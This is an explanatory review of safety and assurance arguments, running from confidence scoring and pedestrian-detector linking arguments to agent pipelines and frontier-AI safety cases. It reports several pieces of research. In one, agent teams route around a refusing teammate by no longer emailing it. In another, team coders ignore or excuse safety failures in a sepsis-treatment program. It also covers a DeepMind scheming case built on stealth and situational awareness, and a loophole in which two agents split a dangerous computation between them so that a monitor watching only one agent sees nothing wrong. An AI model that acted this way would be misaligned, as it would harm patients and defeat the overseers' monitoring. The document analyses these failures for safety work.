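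Bloomfield and Rushby report 33 per cent, but the figures in their table give 14. With their other figures unchanged, a faulty program would have to pass with a faulty oracle more than 80 per cent of the time to produce 33, and the table lists 30 per cent. Either result supports the same lesson about dependence and the same remedy, which is to begin testing only after reviewers have judged the specification easy to test. This roughly halves the chance of accepting a faulty program.

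Software cannot derive such a network from an argument diagram, because the diagram does not show that the program and the oracle come from the same specification. Someone who knows this has to draw the arrows. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple formulas for most steps and a network only where the dependencies are complex, and they suggest that sketching the network should show whether they are. They prefer to use existing theory where specialists have already worked out how two methods combine, such as a kind of testing and a kind of static analysis.

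### Whether the numbers deserve trust

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve earlier techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. One example is an argument that a system controls 21 hazards. With good evidence throughout, the technique being tested gave the top claim a score of 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence about one hazard was bad and cut its score from 0.8 to 0.05, the top claim fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. They then relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the top claim's score dropped to 0.079.

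Bloomfield and Rushby answer that nobody using their method would calculate anything for such an argument, because reviewers would already have rejected the subclaim about the bad hazard and every claim above it. This is a good answer when the subclaim is obviously weak, but less convincing when it is middling. If twenty hazards have 99 per cent confidence and one has 70, the equal average is 97.6 per cent, and whether anyone investigates the 70 depends on how much confidence the reviewers require. Bloomfield and Rushby do also suggest calculating the product of the confidences or the sum of the doubts, since a weak subclaim strongly affects both.

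Splitting a subclaim into smaller pieces can also distort the average confidence. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5. If the author divides the first into ten pieces, each still at 95, the equally weighted average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, and argue that smaller pieces of evidence would justify less confidence. A simpler answer is to divide the weight as well, so that the ten pieces share the half that the original subclaim had and the average stays at 72.5.

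Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that hardly anyone has tested whether these techniques work. Most proposals offered only a worked example that looked plausible. The exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report also relies on worked examples. Their formulas are correct under the stated assumptions, but it is unclear whether assessors can supply good inputs.

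Hafver and colleagues don't use numbers. They mark a claim as true or false only when the evidence is consistent, clear, from a trusted source and produced by a sound method. Otherwise they mark it as uncertain, unless someone can reliably control or check it as an assumption. In their example, software finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself. This doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain. The approach avoids false precision, but it gives the same result whether an argument has one small doubt or many.

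### A test against known outcomes

Confidence can be compared with results in the work of AI agents, which is rare, because a program can check afterwards whether the agent succeeded. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) uses a language model to split the claim that the agent succeeded into subclaims. The same model finds evidence in the record of the agent's actions for each of the lowest-level claims, and scores each claim separately. The method then multiplies the scores, assuming that the claims in each split are independent given the record.

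The researchers tried several formulas on the same splits and scores. The table gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between the calculated confidence and the agents' actual success rate:

| Formula | Office-software tasks (192 runs) | Programming tasks (187 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 13 | 11 |
| Sum of doubts | 22 | 14 |
| Weakest subclaim | 28 | 20 |
| Equal average | 51 | 25 |
| Strongest subclaim | 59 | 29 |

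The average does badly because an agent succeeds only if it meets every condition, just as the claim that a system controls every hazard is true only if it controls each one. High scores on the easy conditions keep the average high despite a low score on the one the agent missed.

The good result from multiplying confidences does not show that the subclaims were independent. In a larger test on office tasks, agents succeeded 39 per cent of the time, and the average confidence was also 39 per cent when Qwen-3.8 27B did the splitting and scoring. Three judge models rated GPT-5.6 Sol's splits as following the rules of entailment better, yet its average confidence was only 15 per cent. Its subclaims also overlapped more, and multiplying overlapping claims counts the same doubt several times. Qwen's close match may therefore be partly due to generous scores offsetting the repeated doubts.

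A figure that is right on average may also be a poor guide to whether a particular run succeeded. Given one successful and one failed programming run, Qwen's product ranked the successful one higher 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking Qwen directly for a single figure raised this to 66 per cent, although those figures were too high overall.

In one office task, the agent entered an invalid status for a support case, noticed the error and corrected it. The splitting model recorded the error but not the correction, and the claim that the agent had followed the rules scored 10 per cent. That lowered the product to 8 per cent, although the agent had succeeded. A user who looked up the lowest-scoring claim could have found the correction in the record and overruled the result.

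## Systems built from learned components and AI agents

Assessors can't say how confident they are that a component does its job until someone has specified the job. Engineers can completely specify the deceleration a car's brakes must deliver and how quickly they must deliver it. A pedestrian detector must mark pedestrians, but nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images contain one, so developers train the detector. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians and adjust a program until its answers match.

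A learned pedestrian detector has no complete specification that could serve as its contract. Engineers can require it to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in images like those in the test set, but this guarantees only an average, and nobody can tell in advance which pedestrians it will miss. The assumption that inputs resemble the test set is also hard to discharge, because there is no agreed way to decide whether a new street scene is similar enough. Errors cluster on hard inputs, such as pedestrians in dark clothes at night.

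Sometimes developers cannot train a system for what they want and have to use a substitute. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that selected high-risk patients for care using their healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though a subclaim that it predicted costs accurately could still have been true.

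Retraining a component causes further trouble because it changes the inputs to other components. Suppose the detector reports pedestrians as half a metre nearer than they are, and engineers have tuned the decision unit to brake half a metre later to compensate. If retraining removes the detector's error, the car brakes half a metre too late. In ordinary software, engineers can often replace a module safely if the new one meets the same specification. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, argue that learned models rarely behave like such modules because they have no explicit specification.

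### From accuracy per image to a safe stop

Suppose the manufacturer reports that the detector is 99 per cent accurate per image. If only one image in a hundred shows a pedestrian, a detector that never marks anybody would also be 99 per cent accurate. Here, the figure therefore means that the detector marks the pedestrian in 99 per cent of the images that show one.

In the contracts for the braking system, the car travels at 50 kilometres per hour, the detector marks the pedestrian at least 20 metres away, and the decision unit orders full braking at 15 metres. The camera takes 30 images per second, so it takes about ten while the car covers the five metres between those points. If one mark is enough to trigger braking, the car brakes too late only when the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten.

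If a detector is 99 per cent accurate per image and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive images is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But another detector with the same accuracy might miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every image and always detect the other ninety-nine, and the car would brake too late for that one. Consecutive images show the same pedestrian against the same background from half a metre closer, so persistent errors are much more plausible than independent ones.

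The harm also depends on speed. At 30 kilometres per hour the car needs only about 6 metres to stop, so it could still stop in time if the detector missed the pedestrian in about 50 consecutive images after the 20-metre point. At 60 kilometres per hour the car needs about 21 metres, so even a detector that marked every pedestrian at 20 metres would be too late.

### The linking argument

Published safety arguments often leave a gap between the vehicle and the detector. The 2021 templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues give a sample claim that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images containing them. No step connects the two figures. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, supply a template for the missing steps, which they call a linking argument. It starts from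 the hazards of the whole vehicle and works down to what the detector must achieve:

1. The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by perception errors, assuming that every other component works as designed.
2. The author splits this limit among the hazards that perception errors can cause, and reserves a share for hazards that nobody has listed.
3. For each hazard, the author works out which sequences of errors are dangerous, and splits the risk into how often the situation arises, how often the dangerous errors occur in it, and how often they end in a crash. Another subclaim is that no other sequence of errors is dangerous in this situation.
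4. The author splits the error rate again by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or crowds.
5. A formula connects the rate of dangerous sequences to the error rate per image, which engineers can test.

Because the hazards in the second step do not overlap, their risks simply add up, and developers can treat the total as a budget.

Salay and colleagues work through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a self-driving car with a top speed of 40 kilometres per hour. Its detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, per second. A tracking program keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. They found from a physical analysis and simulations that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment causes a crash. Rounded up, that is five frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

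The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, then

> chance of 14 or more misses = Σ (from k = 14 to 55) of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55.

In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7 and 11 per cent. The formula then puts the chance of a dangerous sequence at about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. The average, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 for each stopped car.

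Nearly nine tenths of this risk comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them, because a sample of only 67 frames leaves the true miss rate uncertain. With the same miss rate in 1,479 crowded frames, the figure for those scenes would fall from 1 in 485 to about 3 in a million. The linking argument therefore shows that the developers should collect more crowded frames before they try to improve the detector.

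The final result is a risk of at most 2.2 in ten million in each tenth of a second. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, so this bound allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which no company could accept. The true rate may be much lower, because they count every sequence with 14 misses as a crash, though many such sequences are harmless.

But the risk could also be higher, because the formula assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in all the later ones. Suppose one stopped car in a thousand has a shape the detector never recognizes. This would raise the average miss rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, well within the sampling error, yet the risk per stopped car would be at least 1 in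 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. The separate formula that Salay and colleagues propose for unusual cars requires knowing which cars are unusual.

The share reserved for unlisted hazards has a similar weakness. One possible basis cited for it is an American list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of light vehicles, leaving 0.6 per cent. But people were driving those vehicles, and a self-driving car may crash in situations where people rarely do.

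### Checking the loop under an assumption

Driving is a loop in which each detection affects the braking, and the braking affects what the camera records next. Testing a detector on stored images leaves out this feedback. Engineers can include it by replacing the detector with an assumption about its errors and checking the whole loop for every error pattern the assumption allows. Salay and colleagues credit Vaicenavicius and colleagues with a 2020 formal analysis that connects component performance to vehicle safety in one simple driving scenario.

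For the braking system, the assumption could be that once a pedestrian is within 20 metres, the detector never misses them in more than eight consecutive images. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car moves 0.46 metres between images. The detector must therefore mark the pedestrian by the ninth image, when the car has moved at most 4.2 metres and the pedestrian is still 15.8 metres away. The car needs 15 metres to stop, which leaves 0.8 metres for processing delays. The decision unit keeps braking for 0.3 seconds after it loses a pedestrian, exactly the time nine images take, so the brakes never release early.

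This argument covers every permitted pattern of misses and holds whether or not the errors are independent. The engineers still have to support the assumption, and single images cannot do that. They need video from a car that is braking, with its nose dipping. Even then, the assumption will be false for some pedestrians, such as someone the detector never marks. The manufacturer therefore also needs a limit on how often the assumption fails, and can use the linking argument to work out how low that limit has to be.

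### Arguments for whole vehicles

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles have published arguments that start with the vehicle rather than its parts. For example, the top claim in the framework Aurora released in 2021 is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to Salay and colleagues, a typical claim at the bottom is that "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". Aurora thus avoids inferring the vehicle's safety from the detector's test score, but such a claim does not specify how good the detector has to be.

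Tests of the whole vehicle, such as the simulations and long drives under ISO 21448, can fill part of the gap because they include interactions that nobody thought of. But their results apply only to the version tested, and developers often retrain learned components. With a linking argument, a new detector directly affects only the error rates at the bottom, and engineers can recalculate the figures above them. It seems sensible to combine the two, using road tests to check whether the calculated risk was about right.

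Evidence from one vehicle can also be misleading about another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft to persuade regulators to allow it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem's role in the airliner differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

### When a better component makes the system worse

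Wu and colleagues tested an assumption an author might make, that improving one component will improve the whole system or at least not make it worse. They used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. A depth model uses a pair of cameras to estimate how far away everything is, and other models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians.

The depth model works by estimating disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Disparity is large for nearby objects and small for distant ones. The researchers trained one version of the model to minimize errors in depth and another to minimize errors in disparity. They judged both by disparity, and the second version was better, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They retrained the detectors for each version and measured their average precision, a score out of 100:

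| Detector | Object | With the original depth model | With the better depth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Frustum PointNet | Cars | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Point-RCNN | Pedestrians within 20 metres | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians within 20 metres | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Three of the four scores fell. The car score probably fell because the new depth model, though more accurate on average and within 20 metres, is less accurate beyond that distance, where most cars are.

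The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test included only nearby pedestrians, for whom the depth estimates had improved. But the researchers had trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained them only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. Point-RCNN's gain only returned it to its original score.

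These are small models from 2021, and the average drop for cars is only about one point, but the problem does not depend on model size. It arises because the developers' measure of quality for the depth model differed from what the next model needed. An assurance argument with a subclaim that the depth error is below some limit would have the same weakness, however low the limit.

### Pipelines of language models

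Many systems now connect several calls to a language model, each with its own task. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service agent with four modules in sequence: one rewrites the customer's request, one plans, one (the router) chooses a tool, and one writes the reply. They replaced each module's output with a correct one and found that the router caused the most failures.

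Yoon and Kim measured the effect of an obvious repair, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions. Their failure index averages 1.87 when the agent chooses the right first action and 4.69 when it does not. The repair raised the index by 0.24 for a pipeline built on GPT-4o mini and by 0.68 for one built on Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed it for one built on Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that the later module had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, but their evidence is a correlation across only three pipelines. Giving the router a stronger model made no difference, while replacing its outputs with correct ones lowered the index by about 2. Better routing would therefore help, but developers cannot assume that a plausible correction will improve the router's choices.

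Improvements can also overlap. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), researchers added memory, tools and middleware to a coding agent one at a time, and the separate gains added up to 11.1 percentage points. The full system, which also had a new system prompt, gained only 7.3, partly because several of the additions made the agent repeat the same final checks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports that a question-answering agent using a smaller model did worse with more components, scoring 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five.

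The way components exchange messages can matter more than the components themselves. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) gave a small language model five roles in a pipeline for school mathematics problems. The model solved 45 per cent of the problems when the roles exchanged JSON, a structured data format, 82 per cent when they exchanged plain text, and 75 per cent when asked directly, without the pipeline. Subclaims about each role that left out the message format would not have distinguished the pipeline that did better than the model alone from the one that did worse.

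Failures in a system of several agents can be hard to see in the messages the agents exchange. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) examines a pipeline in which one agent collects information about a claim, another evaluates it, and a third decides how true the claim is. The pipeline's verdicts clustered in the middle of the scale much more than a single agent's did, although the intermediate texts were not necessarily incoherent or visibly wrong.

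Changes that are individually harmless can also cause harm when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting faked medical images that proposes and tests changes to itself. In one run, it accepted seven changes at once, each of which had passed as safe. The system had previously been better at recognizing fakes than real images, but afterwards it recognized 94 per cent of the real images and only 72 per cent of the fakes. Ten more rounds of changes did not undo this.

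### Teams of agents

Most of these experiments measure how well a pipeline performs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. It compares the two on ten consulting projects and two software projects in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. In one project, a regional bank wants to raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending.

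On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting teams scored 2.9 points lower than single agents on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more projects, but the gap was still 2.3 points when the researchers left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them found the same gap. When one agent declined to take part, the others got around its refusal by no longer emailing it and passing the work among themselves.

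Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and at least 27 of them had to be treated, at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 patients were all discharged, at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

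A single agent mostly protected the patients. In the team, a project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is or from its results on one other task.

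The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check the finished program for safety failures, and when they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, and each coder could have delivered exactly the module the manager asked for. If an assurance argument had one subclaim per module, every subclaim could be true even though the program missed most of the patients with sepsis.

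Having agents review each other's modules did not solve the problem, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any module. In an assurance argument, the requirements correspond to a subclaim about the finished program, and the coder corresponds to the person who has to support it.

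Srinivasan and colleagues chose the sepsis task because Shen and colleagues had already found a gap there, and designed it so that nobody could meet both goals. Their results therefore show that such failures happen with capable models, but not how often they happen in ordinary work.

### Two theorems about combined agents

The teams in these experiments could have behaved safely and did not. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a different result, about what combined agents are able to do. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules such as "whoever has u₁ and u₂ can obtain f". To find everything that a set of capabilities A makes possible, start with A and keep applying the rules:

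> C₀ = A
>
> Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus every capability whose prerequisites are all in Cᵢ.

When a round adds nothing new, the result is the closure of A, written cl(A). A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose u₁ is reading customers' medical records, u₂ is sending email outside the company, and f, which is forbidden, is leaking the records. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

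> cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent that can only read records is safe, and so is one that can only send email, but the two can leak the records if they work together.

This can happen only if some rule has two or more prerequisites. If every rule had just one, a chain of rules would lead to f from a single starting capability. The agent with that capability could then have reached f alone, so it would not have been safe.

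Spera calls this the first formal proof for combined capabilities, but acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar from logic. McCullough showed something similar for security in the 1980s, with two machines that kept secrets separately but leaked them when connected. Spera adds a simple model that applies to agents that use tools.

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections to find out how common joint prerequisites are. In 42.6 per cent of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together, as when an agent needs both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip. This figure does not measure danger, because the records contain no forbidden capability. It also does not measure how often the prerequisites belong to different agents. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the larger collection. Spera plans to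 repeat the count on two more collections.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that exchange messages. In its construction, a sender transmits one fixed number, and a receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number. Each agent is safe alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver gets no messages and stops, but a pair with matching numbers is unsafe.

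In some systems, no test of individual agents can approve exactly the safe pairs. Suppose sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, but sender 1 is unsafe with receiver 1. A test that approves both safe pairs must approve all four agents, so it also approves the unsafe pair.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems refute the step "each agent is safe, so the group is safe", but not an argument that also contains a claim about the combination. Spera's own method supplies such a claim. Engineers pool the capabilities of all the agents, compute the closure of the combined set, and check whether it contains anything forbidden. This takes little computing time, even for large systems.

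Engineers can also list the smallest unsafe sets in advance, such as {u₁, u₂}, and reject any group whose combined capabilities include one. Spera states that even deciding whether a given set is one of these is computationally hard. This appears to be a mistake, because one can compute the closure of the set, then remove each member in turn and compute the closure of what remains. The difficulty is that there may be far too many such sets to list.

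Franco and Gershenson's receiver looks safe in the test only because nobody sends it a message. A contract would expose this problem by stating the assumption that the receiver's secret number never arrives, and somebody would then have to show that the sender never transmits it. A company could also approve only agents that never run a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive, though it would then reject some pairs of agents that are harmless together.

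Franco and Gershenson describe a loophole even in this. One agent can run the first half of a dangerous calculation and send the result to another, which runs the second half. Neither half is a dangerous program, so a monitor that watches only one agent detects nothing wrong. A monitor that watches both can put the halves together, but watching both may be impossible when the agents belong to different companies.

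Franco and Gershenson also prove that engineers can analyse the whole group as one larger agent, and that this always gives an answer if memory and running time are limited. The answer may take too long to be useful, because ten agents with a thousand possible states each have 10³⁰ combined states. For large groups, engineers have to restrict what the agents can send each other, as they do when they partition programs on a shared processor.

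Checking the combined capabilities also requires a complete list of the rules. This is realistic for a fixed set of tools with known functions, but much less so for agents that can write and run new programs. A program may combine tools in a way that nobody listed, and an unsafe group would then pass the check. Even with a perfect list, the sepsis team would have passed. Its coders already had the ability to test and repair the finished program, so the engineers would have had to test what the team produced.

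## Splitting the safety claim for a general-purpose AI model

Unlike the agents in the sepsis experiment, which had one program to write, a general-purpose AI model such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude has no single task or fixed setting. Its users may want software, medical advice or a wedding speech. A safety case for releasing it needs a top claim such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable risk". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so developers and researchers have tried several ways of dividing it.

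### Categories, arguments, capabilities and pathways

The broadest split is by category of risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, gives cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI as examples. The side-claim is that the list includes every major category and that risks that are acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. The second part could fail even if the first holds. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and the developer holds each of three categories to that limit. All three subclaims could be true while the total risk was nearly 3 in 10,000.

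A split by type of argument separates the reasons for thinking a model will not cause a particular harm. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop it (a control argument), or that it would behave well even if it had the ability and the opportunity (a trustworthiness argument). Any one of these arguments is enough if fully established. But in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Anthropic's Samuel Bowman calls a similar division into capability, alignment and control inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

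Developers can also identify the capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe and argue that it has none of them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch such a case in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, with a list of red lines and evidence that the model crosses none. They do not claim that the sketch is sound, which would require that no model could cause unacceptable harm without crossing a line on the list.

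In a split by risk pathway, the developer lists the sequences of events by which the model could lead to harm and argues that each is blocked or very unlikely. Like a split by hazard, this needs a complete list. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends citing the scenarios and estimates from risk modelling as evidence that the developer has found all the key hazards.

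### The side-claim in the cyber-misuse template

Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch of their template. They divide the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into two subclaims:

1. The model would not uplift attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, even with no safeguards in place.
2. The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

"Uplifting" attackers means letting them work at the level of a more skilled group, for example by turning a technical non-expert into the equivalent of an apprentice hacker. Conventional attacks resemble known ones, so the developer can list them and test the model. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer would monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and keep a procedure for taking the model offline.

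The template's side-claim is that conventional and novel attacks together are all the attacks that matter. Goemans and colleagues consider this true by logic, because "novel" means "not conventional", so they give no evidence for it. Every attack is indeed either conventional or novel, but the first subclaim is about uplift, and a model could make conventional attacks more harmful in other ways. Suppose a novice breaks into five poorly protected companies a year, then uses the model to break into fifty with the same simple methods. The novice is no more skilled and the attacks are not novel, so both subclaims could be true even though the harm is ten times greater.

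Neither subclaim would cover an AI system that carries out a conventional attack on its own initiative either, because there is no human attacker to uplift. Goemans and colleagues mention larger numbers of attacks and autonomous attacks as subjects for further work, though in 2024 they considered autonomous attacks speculative. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

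The side-claim would therefore have to add that a model can increase the risk from conventional attacks only by raising a human attacker's skill. That is false, so it would be better to widen the first subclaim to cover both the number of attacks and those carried out without a human attacker.

The second subclaim has a different problem, because monitoring and an emergency procedure can limit how long a novel attack continues but cannot show that the risk is zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, objects that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim with no argument in between. The evidence fits better if the developer weakens the claim to "no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks". The developer then has to state in the side-claim that the remaining risk from novel attacks is still acceptable when added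 to the risk from conventional ones.

Further down, the template splits conventional attacks into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert looking for weaknesses in a power grid's software. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the easiest combinations, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This split requires another side-claim, that no important combination is missing. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need their help to support that claim.

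### Stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that splits the claim by capability. It concerns misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, and especially scheming, which is pursuing such aims covertly. The case depends on two capabilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to apply that knowledge.

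The top claim is that the model, as used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the work of a team led by Stephen Barrett, sets out the two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

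Writing H for "the misaligned model can cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

> H implies (S and A). Not S, or not A. Therefore not H.

The inference is valid. If the model could cause severe harm, it would have both capabilities by the first premise, and the second premise rules that out.

Google DeepMind tested the model on tasks designed to require stealth or situational awareness, but these tests provide evidence about only the second premise. If a misaligned model could cause severe harm without stealth, the conclusion might be false even if perfect tests had shown that Gemini is incapable of stealth.

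The case supports its claim about stealth by comparing the model with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model would need similar skill to succeed under comparable oversight. This assumes that AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways and that the company oversees them at least as closely as it oversees employees. For situational awareness, the case cites expert consensus, but the reviewers found that the cited works support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

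The reviewers also recommended replacing the "or" in the second premise with "and". Their reason was that a model with only one of the two capabilities might still cause severe harm, for example if its instructions supplied the facts about its situation that it could not work out for itself. The revised argument would be:

> H implies (S or A). Not S, and not A. Therefore not H.

This is also valid. Its first premise, that a harmful model needs at least one of the capabilities, is weaker and so easier to defend, but the developer now has to show that the model lacks both. Google DeepMind had already tested for both, so the change seems worthwhile. However, both versions are unsound if some severe harms require neither capability.

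### Six reviewers and three months

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, whose researchers explained what they meant by the top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers checked the logic, read the cited literature and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. They also analyzed the pathways to severe harm themselves to see whether all of them required stealth and situational awareness.

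The reviewers concluded that some pathways do not require both capabilities. For instance, an employee's mistake might let an unreliable model do great damage even if the model has no hidden aim. The case has no side-claim that every pathway requires both capabilities, and the reviewers list missing side-claims among its general faults. They wanted a justification for each step, showing that its subclaims are complete and do not interact, and that any theory behind the step applies.

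The reviewers also found the scope of the case unclear. The top claim covers all severe harm, but the paper is mostly about harm through scheming. "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers used a New York law and British government guidance to set their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

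Google DeepMind's wider safety framework sorts risks into misuse by people, automated AI research, and misalignment. The reviewers point out that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. The framework also omits mistakes and the risks of several AI systems interacting, although the company's researchers discuss both elsewhere.

The second premise had problems too. The reviewers modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that the tests covered only the AI model itself. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in real use. They judged the situational awareness tests similarly.

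Even so, the reviewers praised the case for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was meant only as research.

### Do accidents count against a premise about misaligned AI?

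The reviewers' main counterexamples to the first premise are two accidents that caused large losses without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

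CrowdStrike is an example of severe harm as the reviewers define it, but Knight Capital is not, because its loss was less than half of their billion-dollar threshold. One statement supporting the first premise is that people "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If it is meant to apply to companies in general, CrowdStrike is a counterexample.

The accident's implications for a misaligned model are less clear. A faulty update does the same damage whether or not its author intended it, so if an innocent error can cause severe harm, causing such harm cannot require the stealth of a top human in every organisation. This seems enough to show that the premise is not true in general. But companies release enormous numbers of updates, and very few cause a disaster. The CrowdStrike accident shows that such harm is possible, but it does not show that a model trying to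 cause it would be likely to succeed, or that the same error would have got through Google's oversight, which is what the premise is about.

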